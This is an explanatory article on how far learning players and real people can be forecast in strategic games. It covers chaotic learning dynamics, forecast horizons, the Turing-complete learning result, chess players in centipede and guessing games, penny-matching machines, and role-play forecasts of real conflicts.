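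The program draws up provisional answers to the first few questions, runs the programs in those questions for a limited number of steps, and checks that the answers are consistent. It then adds another question, runs the programs for longer, and checks again. If it can't find consistent answers, it changes earlier ones. It changes each answer only a finite number of times, but nobody can tell whether the last change has happened.

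A player who has to move now gets an estimate without knowing how far off it could be. Even with a perfect oracle, the theorems guarantee good play only eventually, with no limit on how many rounds that takes. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, although they hope it will lead to practical methods.

The players must also share an oracle. Different oracles can give different answers, for example about programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for independent players, and suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption is also open to part of Nachbar's complaint, because players who share an oracle have coordinated, before the first round, how they will reason about one another.

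## How far ahead can an observer forecast players who keep adjusting?

A silent observer can often predict two learning players better than they can predict each other. If the observer knows exactly how the players learn and what each result is worth to them, and nothing happens by chance, the observer can calculate everything they will do from their starting point. How far ahead the forecast stays accurate depends on how precisely the observer knows that starting point and how fast small errors grow.

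### Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who keep adjusting how often they show rock, paper and scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A tie is worth ε to the first player and −ε to the second, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player changes the frequency of each move by this rule:

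rate of change of a move's frequency = its frequency × (the move's average payoff − the player's average payoff).

Suppose ties are worth nothing and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. A player who currently uses all three equally earns 0, so the player's frequency of paper rises at a rate of 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.08 per unit of time, and the frequency of scissors falls at the same rate. The opponent is also adjusting to this player. The model assumes that both change gradually enough for luck in individual rounds to average out, so the frequencies change without randomness.

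When ties were worth nothing, the frequencies followed regular loops. When ε was 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points still led to regular loops, but others led to *chaos*. Chaotic play follows a fixed rule but never settles into a repeating pattern, and two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different play. In one set of simulations, the second player always started with 50 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 25 percent scissors. The first player started with 50 percent rock, 1 to 5 percent paper, and scissors for the rest. With ε at 0.25, play was chaotic if the first player started with 1, 2 or 3 percent paper but regular with 4 or 5. With ε at 0.5, play was also chaotic at 4 percent.

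An observer who knows the game and the learning rule may still not know whether play will be regular or chaotic. Sato and colleagues point out that in systems like this a regular path lies arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so even a very good measurement of the starting point may not be enough to determine which kind of path the players are on.

The number of players also matters. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte found that ordinary rock-paper-scissors never becomes chaotic under this kind of learning with two players, but does when three players each play the other two (*Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, 2020).

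### How quickly a small error grows

The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast two very similar starting points move apart, averaged over a long time. If the exponent is L per round, a small initial error d grows to about d × e^(Lt) after t rounds. An observer who can tolerate an error of D can therefore forecast until

d × e^(LT) = D.

Dividing by d and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

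T = (1/L) ln(D/d).

For example, suppose L is 0.1 per round, and the observer knows the players' frequencies to within 0.001 (d) and can tolerate an error of 0.1 (D). D/d is then 100, so the horizon is ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 rounds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 rounds. If the error instead grew by d each round, the same improvement would make the horizon a thousand times longer.

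| Initial error | Horizon if errors grow exponentially (L = 0.1) | Horizon if errors grow in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 rounds | 100 rounds |
| 0.000001 | 115 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
| 0.000000001 | 184 rounds | 100,000,000 rounds |

In Sato and colleagues' simulations, the largest exponent was about 0.049 per unit of time when ε was 0.25, and 0.062 when ε was 0.5. With the same initial and tolerated errors as in the first row, an observer could forecast about 94 units of time ahead in the first case and 75 in the second.

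An initial error of 0.001 is optimistic for an observer who sees only the moves. Estimating a frequency of about one third that precisely takes roughly 220,000 rounds, and the players will have changed long before then. An observer who can read the frequencies from a program's memory to 16 decimal places has a horizon of about 345 rounds at L = 0.1. An observer with an exact copy of both programs, including any random numbers they use, starts with no error and can forecast any number of rounds ahead.

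The formula is only a guide, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues explain in *Predictability*, a review of forecasting in physics. The formula assumes that the error stays very small, but two frequencies can never differ by more than 1, so the error must eventually stop growing. The exponent is also a long-run average, and errors may grow much faster at some times than at others. A slight mistake about the learning rule limits the forecast too, even if the observer knows the starting point perfectly.

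The horizon also applies only to forecasts of how often players make each move. Even an observer who forecast those frequencies perfectly wouldn't know which move a player will make next.

### Random games with 50 moves

Rock-paper-scissors might be an unusual case. To find out how common chaos is, Galla and Farmer generated random two-player games with 50 possible moves per player in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011).

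Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it at each step:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current frequencies.

The player then uses each move with a frequency proportional to e^(β × score). The number α measures how quickly the player forgets. If α is 0.01, a payoff from 100 steps ago counts for 37 percent of its original value, while if α is 0.1, it counts for almost nothing. The number β measures how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. In most of the simulations β is 0.01, so the player uses a move 2.7 times as often as one that scores 100 points less.

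Galla and Farmer also varied how far the players' interests conflicted, using a correlation Γ between their payoffs. At −1, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and at 0 their payoffs are unrelated. The version they published in 2013 distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, including one that occurs when players have similar interests:

| Players | What happens in the long run | What an observer can forecast |
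|---|---|---|
| Short memory, nearly opposite interests | The frequencies settle at a single fixed point | The final frequencies, from any start |
| Long memory, less strongly opposed or unrelated interests | The frequencies cycle or become chaotic | All later frequencies in a regular cycle, but only those within the horizon in chaos |
| Long memory, similar interests | The frequencies settle at one of many fixed points | The final frequencies, if the observer knows the start well enough |

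These are typical results, and individual games near the boundaries varied. Some runs were irregular for a long time and then suddenly settled, so an observer who has seen only irregular play can't be sure it will continue.

In the most complicated chaotic runs, a player would go for long periods hardly ever using a particular move, with frequencies as low as 10^−72, and then use it very often for a short time. The players' total payoff was also steady for a while and then fluctuated sharply. Galla and Farmer compare this to financial markets, where calm and volatile periods alternate, and suggest that markets may behave this way simply because they are complicated games.

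An observer who doesn't know the learning rule could look through the record for an earlier moment that resembles the present and see what happened next. This can work if only a few quantities vary independently. To match each quantity to within a tenth of its range, about 100 past observations may be enough if there are two quantities, but 20 quantities could require 10^20. Sato and colleagues estimate that the data needed becomes enormous above about five dimensions, and many of the chaotic paths in the 50-move games had more than that. Galla and Farmer therefore suspect that in some games no way of learning from past play would help the players either.

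Play is less likely to settle down in games with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) calculated that, when games have many possible moves, the range of settings in which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, studied 100 players who each had only two actions and played all the others at every step. They found the same three kinds of behaviour. If neither action has a built-in advantage, their theory predicts that play settles when α/β is greater than (1 + Γ)/2, which is 0.25 when Γ is −0.5. In a simulation with α/β at 0.3, all the players ended up choosing evenly between their two actions, while in the same game at 0.1 they kept fluctuating. Giving the players a built-in reason to prefer one action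 made play more stable.

### What an observer can still forecast

Chaos rules out detailed long-range forecasts, but an observer can still predict some properties of chaotic play indefinitely far ahead. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that play in Sato and colleagues' game stays at a constant distance from equilibrium, by a particular measure. In rock-paper-scissors, this means the product of the two players' six move frequencies never changes.

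An observer can use this to work out limits on how often the players will use each move. Suppose they start from the most chaotic of the starting points described above, where the first player plays 50 percent rock, 1 percent paper and 49 percent scissors, and the second plays 50, 25 and 25 percent. The product of the six frequencies is about 0.000077. If one frequency became too small, the others could not grow enough to keep the product the same, because each player's three frequencies must add up to 1. So neither player will ever use any move less than about 0.8 percent of the time or more than about 90 percent.

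The observer also knows the players' long-run average payoffs, which are the same as in equilibrium. With ε at 0.25, the first player gains about 0.083 per round on average and the second loses the same amount. Play keeps returning almost exactly to where it started. Not all chaotic play has these regularities, though. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes another model of learning in which play doesn't return like this and players do worse on average than in equilibrium.

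A system's long-run average can be predictable even when its daily behaviour is chaotic. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, studied drivers who choose between two roads every day. Each road gets slower as more drivers use it, and drivers shift towards whichever was faster the day before. If there are many drivers or they adjust quickly, they overshoot, and the share on each road can vary chaotically. The long-run average share still equals the equilibrium share, whatever the starting point.

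An observer can't simply use that average to calculate other averages. Suppose the roads are identical and the share of drivers on the first alternates between 10 and 90 percent. The average share is 50 percent, as in equilibrium, but the average delay is 64 percent higher than with an even split, because at any time nine in ten drivers are on the crowded road.

To forecast costs, the observer needs to know how often each share occurs. Bielawski and colleagues show that chaotic play can have a stable long-run distribution of shares, from which an observer can calculate average costs and payoffs. But a game may have more than one long-run distribution. With some settings, the drivers settle into a four-day cycle from some starting points and a six-day cycle from others. An observer who doesn't know the starting point well enough can't tell which cycle will occur.

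Random shocks change what an observer can forecast. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) added continual random shocks to a broad family of learning rules. They proved that every player eventually comes very close to using a single action all the time, and keeps returning to this extreme, though not necessarily with the same action. An observer may still forecast which actions the players will keep using. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option that always has a worse payoff than losing. Once the players have almost stopped using it, they are likely to keep avoiding it, even if nobody can predict which of the other three they will favour next month.

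Nobody yet has a general, efficient way to find all the patterns that play might settle into. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) poses this as an open problem for the same learning rule that Sato and colleagues used.

### Learning that imitates a computer

An observer who knew the exact starting point of a chaotic game could, in principle, calculate play as far ahead as needed. But even this observer would have no general method for answering some questions about future play.

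Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that Sato and colleagues' learning rule can approximate practically any system that changes over time according to fixed equations. In one of their example games, the frequencies of the players' actions reproduce the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model famous for the "butterfly effect".

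A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved a stronger result in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*. They constructed a two-player game in which learning can carry out any computation that a computer can. The program and its input determine the players' starting frequencies. Each possible output corresponds to a region of frequencies, and play enters that region exactly when the program stops with that output.

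The proof combines two earlier results. Mathematicians studying fluids had found a system of equations whose solutions can simulate any computer program. Andrade and colleagues adapted these equations so that all 18 variables stay positive, then used a method from their 2021 paper to turn them into a game. The method is exact for equations of this kind, so it introduces no errors that could grow and spoil the computation. The game may need up to about 10^17 actions, although they think a smaller one would probably be enough.

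No general method can determine whether play will ever enter a given region, because such a method could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

An observer can find out whether play will enter the region in the first million units of time by calculating that far. Finding out whether play will ever enter is harder. If it does, a long enough calculation will show it, but while play hasn't yet entered, the observer may have no way to know whether it will.

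Andrade and colleagues conclude that no general method can determine whether learning will reach an equilibrium either, because reaching an equilibrium is a special case of reaching a region. That conclusion needs further argument, because a special case of an undecidable question can be decidable, and the regions in their construction represent a program's outputs rather than equilibria. Andrade and colleagues also point out that the question may be decidable for particular games and learning rules.

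Andrade and colleagues' theorem assumes that players adjust continuously and with unlimited precision. For players who adjust in separate steps, they proved only that learning can imitate computations of limited length. Small differences between stepwise and continuous learning can add up, and it is not known whether stepwise learning can imitate a computer indefinitely.

Knowing a learner's rule may not be enough to exploit it. Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, proved that finding even a nearly optimal plan against a known learner can be NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every case. This holds even in a class of games whose equilibria are easy to compute.

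### Do people learn like this?

Galla and Farmer chose their learning rule partly because economists had used similar rules to describe how people learn in experiments. The typical α/β estimated from those experiments is about 0.03, which would put many games in or near the chaotic range. But the estimates varied widely, and participants had only a few possible moves, so it is uncertain whether people would learn the same way with 50 moves.

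In theory, play can be chaotic even when players have few moves to choose from. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos in a model of two players with two actions each. Laboratory experiments have given clearer evidence of cycles than of chaos. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had people play repeatedly against randomly chosen members of a group, and the group's mix of moves kept cycling. Chaos would be harder to recognise, because it can look like random noise when many quantities vary at once.

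A more basic problem is that people may change how they learn. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* describes this as likely, and it would make a forecast based on a fixed learning rule wrong however well the observer had measured the starting point. For example, a player who notices that the opponent's choices follow a regular cycle can start anticipating them, which will break the cycle.

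Sato and colleagues argue that chaotic learning is more realistic because it gives an intelligent opponent little to exploit. They conjecture that if both players learn in a sufficiently sophisticated way, they will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic. An observer could then forecast the players' frequencies indefinitely at equilibrium but only for a limited time under chaos.

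## How predictable are people in games of strategy?

The observer knows the rule that the simulated learners follow, but has to work out how real people reason. Strong chess players seem a good place to start, because they have practised looking ahead for years. If backward induction can predict anyone's choices, it should predict theirs.

### Chess players in the centipede game

Two teams of economists had players at chess tournaments play the centipede game for money and got opposite results. In both experiments, the total prize started at $5 and doubled each time a player continued, and whoever stopped the game took four fifths of it. As in Ann and Bob's version, the first player should stop immediately by backward induction, but students rarely do. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of 662 games ended on the first turn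 in the first laboratory study, by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 percent of chess players stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) goes through their data. There were 211 games, and a grandmaster moved first in 26 of them. Of the 29 international masters, who rank just below grandmasters, 76 percent stopped immediately. When students played, 7.5 percent did.

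Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments in 2008. Only 3.9 percent of first players stopped immediately, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did. The table gives the payoffs and, for each turn, the share of players who stopped among those who reached it.

| Turn | Who decides | First player gets by stopping here | Second player gets | Players who stopped in Levitt and colleagues' experiment |
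|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 | 10.2% |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 | 19.3% |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 | 35.2% |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 | 58.7% |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 | 63.2% |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 | |

*(The first two payoff columns show what each player receives if the game ends on that turn.)*

An observer who used the first study to predict what grandmasters would do in the second would have been wrong all 16 times.

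### Beliefs, generosity and design

As in Ann and Bob's game, continuing can make sense for a player who cares only about money. With these payoffs, continuing pays more on average than taking $4 if the opponent is more than 1 in 7 likely to continue. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, about 90 percent of second players continued, and first players who continued earned $44.85 on average.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij also think that beliefs about the opponent matter. They had students play against chess players in a laboratory, and the games ended much closer to the backward-induction result than when students played each other. The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports that the games were ten times as likely to end immediately. The students had reason to expect chess players to play differently, and they presumably hadn't become better at backward induction themselves.

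Stopping immediately may not have been the most profitable choice, even among the Spanish tournament players. Causal Methods' figures include eleven games in which an international master or a FIDE master (the next title down) moved first and continued. The opponent stopped on the second turn in eight games, and the first player stopped on the third turn in the other three. The first players averaged $5.82, more than the $4 they had turned down. Eleven games are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that everyone who continued was making a mistake.

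On the last turn of the game in Levitt and colleagues' experiment, the second player chose between $128 and $64. Nobody moved afterwards, so beliefs about what the other player would do next can't explain the choice. Seven of the 19 players who got that far chose the $64, which raised the other player's prize from $32 to $256. One grandmaster whose game reached the last turn explained that he would have stopped against an enemy, "but this man is my friend".

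A player needs only a little generosity to continue in this game. If the player continues on the first turn and the opponent stops on the second, the player loses $2 and the opponent gains $7. The ratio is the same on every turn, so anyone who values $3.50 for the opponent more than $1 for themselves should continue every time, whatever they expect the opponent to do.

Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, asked participants how much they valued each possible result, including the opponent's payment, and what they expected the opponent to do. When the prizes grew quickly, a sizeable minority preferred to let the opponent stop on the next turn rather than stop themselves. Selfish participants correctly expected to meet such people, so they continued too. When Healy made the prizes grow more slowly and gave almost everything to whoever stopped, the first player ended the vast majority of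 games immediately.

Iriberri and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 16 versions of the game. They compared several explanations of each participant's choices and found that generosity explained very little. Most participants who departed from backward induction seemed either to make errors, with costly errors rarer, or to reason only a few steps about the opponent. The two studies may not conflict, because generosity costs more in some of the games Iriberri and colleagues added. They chose many of their games because these explanations can't be told apart in the usual version, where the prizes grow fast. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed the experiments and found that the payoffs were among the strongest influences on whether people continue.

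The two groups of chess players faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs can't explain why they behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues' players also played other games against the same opponent, but the order made no difference, and only 1.9 percent of the pairs who played the centipede game first stopped immediately. Levitt and colleagues didn't tell players that their opponent was a chess player, though most players probably assumed it. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing on a draw or sharing prize money, but this could be just as true in Spain. Nobody has shown why the results differ.

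### The same players in the race to 100

To test whether their players could do backward induction at all, Levitt and colleagues also had them play the race to 100. The winner of that game takes the whole prize, and players' generosity and beliefs about their opponent matter much less.

In one version, players added 1 to 9 each turn, so a player could win by always reaching the next multiple of 10. In 57 percent of games, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. In the version described earlier, where players could also add 10, only 13 percent of games had a winner who started with 1 and made no mistakes. In nearly two thirds, no player took control until 78 or 89, the last two totals that guarantee a win. Even then, a quarter of the players who could have reached 89 failed to do so.

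Backward induction gives an equally definite forecast in both versions, but it describes players' choices much better in the easier one. Levitt and colleagues suggest that this is because the easier version's pattern, multiples of 10, is easier to notice. Players also did better in the harder version if they had played the easier one first. A player was in control by a total of 12 in 29 percent of those games, compared with 14 percent when the harder version came first. To forecast a player's moves, an observer therefore needs to know which puzzles the player has seen before, as well as how good they are at chess.

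Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten continued. So an inability to reason backwards doesn't explain why they continued.

### How many steps do people think ahead?

Game theorists often describe limited reasoning with *level-k* models. A level-0 player doesn't think about what other players will do and may choose at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

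In the usual example, a guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33 and so picks 22. The next levels pick about 15 and 10. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because at any higher number each player would want to go lower than the rest.

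In ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, the experimenters compare their online game with earlier ones:

| Participants | Average guess | Winning target |
|---|---|---|
| First round of Rosemarie Nagel's laboratory experiment | 36.7 | 24.49 |
| Ariel Rubinstein's online experiment | 36.2 | 24.13 |
| Chess players online | 32.2 | 21.48 |
| Readers of *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, a German science magazine | 22.1 | 14.72 |
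| Readers of the *Financial Times* | 18.9 | 12.61 |

The averages in the first three groups were close to a level-1 guess, so the best guess was close to level 2. The magazine and newspaper readers had more time and seem to have reasoned about one step further. Two of the winning chess players said they had expected most people to pick about 33, so they picked two thirds of that.

The equilibrium would have been a bad guess in all five games. Among the chess players, someone who picked the equilibrium, 0, missed the target by 21.5, as much as someone who picked 43. A level-1 player who picked 33 missed by only about 12. Reinhard Selten, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on equilibrium, described game theory as a tool for proving theorems rather than for playing games.

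Chess skill hardly affected people's guesses. The 28 grandmasters guessed 33 on average, slightly higher than everyone else. The experimenters considered that the grandmasters might have seen the solution but expected others to miss it. But Bühren and Frank (2012), in *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares*, report that grandmasters still guessed much like other people when they played only against opponents of about their own strength.

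Experienced four-in-a-row players plan several moves ahead, but that is a different skill from the one the guessing game requires. In four-in-a-row or chess, a player can assume that the opponent wants to win and look for the opponent's best reply. The best choice in the guessing game depends on how far the others will think, which a player can't work out from the rules.

An average also doesn't show how individuals reason. A group can average 33 because everyone picks 33, or because a third pick 0 and the rest pick about 50. A low level may mean that a player can't reason further or doesn't expect others to. Healy describes an experiment by Terri Kneeland that measures more directly what people believe about each other. In her "ring game", one player has a choice that is best whatever the others do, the next player's best choice depends on the first player's, and so on. Kneeland estimated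 that 93 percent of participants were rational, meaning they would take an option that is always best, and that 71 percent were also confident that others would. The share fell considerably with each further step.

In the guessing game, a predictor who overestimates how many steps ahead people think will forecast numbers that are too low. In matching pennies, overestimating by one step can make the forecast the opposite of what the person does. In Poe's "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy guesses whether an opponent is holding an even or odd number of marbles. If a simple opponent has just won with an even number, the boy expects him to switch to odd. He expects a slightly cleverer opponent to reject that switch as too obvious and stay with even. If the boy mistakes the simple opponent for the clever one, he will guess even and lose, although his reasoning is more sophisticated than his opponent's.

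### Machines that guess which side of the penny comes next

Tossing a coin defeats this kind of reasoning, but people who try to be random without a coin tend to fall into patterns. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built machines to exploit these patterns.

*SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes a penny-matching machine built from relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. Hagelbarger hoped that machines that could adapt to changing surroundings would be useful to a telephone company whose customers' needs kept changing. Shannon built a simpler version. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes a 1953 memo in which Shannon says his machine plays more like Poe's schoolboy than as the mathematician John von Neumann recommended, which was to randomise. Randomising is safe but never takes advantage of an opponent's habits.

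Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes Shannon's explanation of how it works. The machine keeps track of three things about the player's last two choices:

- whether the player won or lost the first time;
- whether the player then kept to the same side or switched;
- whether the player won or lost the second time.

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. For each one, the machine records whether the player then kept the same side or switched. Suppose a player wins with heads, stays with heads and wins again. If the player switched to tails the last two times this happened, the machine predicts another switch and chooses its own side accordingly. If it hasn't recorded the same response twice in a row, it chooses at random.

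Someone who knew the rule and could keep track of all eight situations could, by this description, win three quarters of the rounds, although Boing Boing says that the game is very difficult to beat. Suppose the player has switched twice in a row in some situation. The machine now predicts a switch, so the player stays and is certain to win. The last two choices now differ, so the next time the situation arises the machine chooses at random. The player stays again and wins half the time. After two stays in a row, the machine predicts a third, so the player switches and is certain to win. The player can keep alternating between certain wins and even chances, which gives an average of 75 percent.

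The machine therefore has an advantage only over people who don't know its rule or can't keep track of what it has stored. A player who knew the rule and kept track of the stored data would use the machine's forecasts against it, as Scriven's counterpredictive agent does.

A human opponent gains much less from such habits, and a player would hardly notice the advantage. Eliaz and Rubinstein's guessers won about 53 percent of the time. It takes about 1,100 rounds for that rate to be two standard errors above 50 percent, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A machine can keep a record for as many rounds as necessary.

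More recent programs also model how the opponent reasons. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) presents a program for Shannon's game that combines a relative of the level-k model with Bayesian learning. The program keeps updating its model of the human player and uses the model's predictions to choose its moves.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit the same kind of habit. Wang, Xu and Zhou found that groups of players go through cycles, which they explained by individuals' tendency to choose differently after a win, a loss and a tie. Suppose someone who has just won with rock plays rock again half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always answers with paper in this situation can't be sure what the player will choose in any one round, but will win 50 percent of those rounds, tie 25 percent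 and lose 25 percent. If the player chose at random, each result would have a one-in-three chance.

### Forecasting choices in 2,416 games

Most experiments use a handful of games that researchers chose because they were interesting. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used 2,416 computer-generated games to find out how predictable people are more generally. In each game, two players chose between two actions at the same time. The study recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 Americans, who each played up to 20 games, with a new opponent each time. Participants didn't learn the results until the end, so they couldn't adapt to what others had done.

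Here is one of the games. The first number in each cell is the participant's payoff, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Participant chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 participant thinks the other player is equally likely to choose C or D, so B is worth only slightly more on average than A (24.5 against 23.5). A level-2 participant expects the other player to reason at level 1 and choose C, because C is worth 11 on average to that player and D only 4.5. B is then worth 34 and A only 17.

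Both levels prefer B, but the level-2 participant has a much stronger reason to. This matters because Zhu and colleagues assume that people make errors, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. In their model, a participant chooses B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−η × (value of B − value of A))),

where a higher η means fewer errors. If η is 0.2, for example, a level-1 participant chooses B 55 percent of the time. A level-2 participant who assumes that the other player makes errors at the same rate chooses B 88 percent of the time. (These figures leave out the model's adjustment for people's dislike of risk.)

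The researchers compared such models with a neural network that received only the eight payoffs and learned to forecast what share of people would choose each action. They tested every forecast on games they hadn't used to fit it. The detailed results are in the 2024 preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues:

| Forecast | Average squared error | R², or how well it tracks differences between games |
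|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.088 | 0.00 |
| Equilibrium | 0.163 | 0.22 |
| Level 1, with errors and dislike of risk | 0.022 | 0.75 |
| Level 2, with error rates that depend on the game | 0.011 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.007 | 0.92 |

Equilibrium theory had a larger squared error than always forecasting 50 percent. It gives some indication of which action will be more popular, but its forecasts are too extreme. If it predicts that everyone will choose B and 60 percent do, its squared error is 0.16, while a forecast of 50 percent has an error of 0.01. Assuming that people think just one step ahead and make mistakes removes most of the error.

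The level-2 model in the table improves on this by using a neural network to estimate how error-prone people will be in each game. People made fewer errors when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They made more when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, or when the better action depended heavily on what the other player did. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people also tended to take longer and feel less certain in games rated as more difficult based on these features, although the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

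The network's typical error was about 8.5 percentage points, and much of this was probably sampling noise. The data included only about 39 choices per game, so even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each action would typically be off by about 6.5 points.

Forecasting what one person will do is much harder. If 70 percent of people choose B, the best guess about a stranger is B, and it will be wrong 30 percent of the time. In these games, at most about 80 percent of people, on average, chose the more popular action. (This limit follows from the squared error of the 50 percent forecast. The square root of that error, about 0.3, is the most the shares could differ from one half on average.) So an observer who knows nothing about the individual can't be right more than about 80 percent of the time, even with a perfect forecast of every share. Knowing the person's choices in other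 games might help, but Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games rather than between people.

The study also left out every game in which equilibrium requires randomising, such as matching pennies. In the remaining games, players could often do well even if their opponent knew their choice in advance. The network's accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it would predict people who have a reason to hide their next move.

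## How well can moves in real conflicts and negotiations be forecast?

Someone forecasting a strike or a takeover battle has to guess what each side wants, may overlook some of the options and may not know who else will get involved, whereas in a laboratory game the experimenter fixes the prizes and lists the actions. The most direct evidence on how well people forecast such conflicts comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, who gave the same descriptions of real conflicts to game theorists, to students and to groups who acted them out.

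### Game theorists, students and role-players

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested forecasts of decisions in six past conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Everyone received a description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the real one. Some participants, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists worked by email and could use any method.

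The role-players, also mostly students, each received one role and read about it before reading about the conflict. They then met the other characters and negotiated, often for about an hour. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Green counted each group's decision as one forecast.

On average across the six conflicts, the role-players were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the people using their own judgement 28 percent. Random guesses would have been right 27 percent of the time.

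The game theorists did better than chance largely because of one case, in which the directors of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its drugs. The game theorists forecast this decision correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the role-players. The other side in this conflict was the drug's consumers, whom nobody played. When Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, looked only at conflicts where the two sides interacted, the game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the role-players 61 percent.

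Other researchers suggested that game theorists might do better with different kinds of conflict. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore left out the drug case and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast in their research. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Conflict | Chance | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
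|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners argue over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company tries to take over another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steel company's managers disagree about buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
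| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had told Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong what they expected. Their median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-playing by novices.

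Role-play forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' forecasts in all eight conflicts. Eight is a small sample, but if the two methods were equally good, this would happen by luck only once in 256 times. Game theorists with more experience were no more accurate, and neither were those who spent longer on the task.

These results are better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Of the 558 people Green first invited, 21 sent in forecasts, and he found no evidence that they had built formal models. Some of those who declined said that game theory was the wrong tool for the task or that they would need to know more about what the parties wanted. Backward induction requires the parties' payoffs, which a short description of a conflict doesn't state.

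Forecasts also improved when Green pooled them. The role-playing groups' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was right in three. Pooling fails when most groups make the same mistake. In the Dutch artists' conflict, the government gave in to the artists' demands, but the role-players most often reached a different, though similar, decision.

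### Why acting it out might help

Suppose a union and managers negotiate in four steps, with three plausible responses at each step. The negotiation could then go 3^4 = 81 ways. A lone forecaster has to imagine how the union would answer an offer, then how the managers would react, and an early mistake makes the later predictions irrelevant. A role-player only has to decide what to do next, after seeing what the other side has just done. Each group of role-players follows one of the 81 paths, and running several groups gives some idea of which endings are common.

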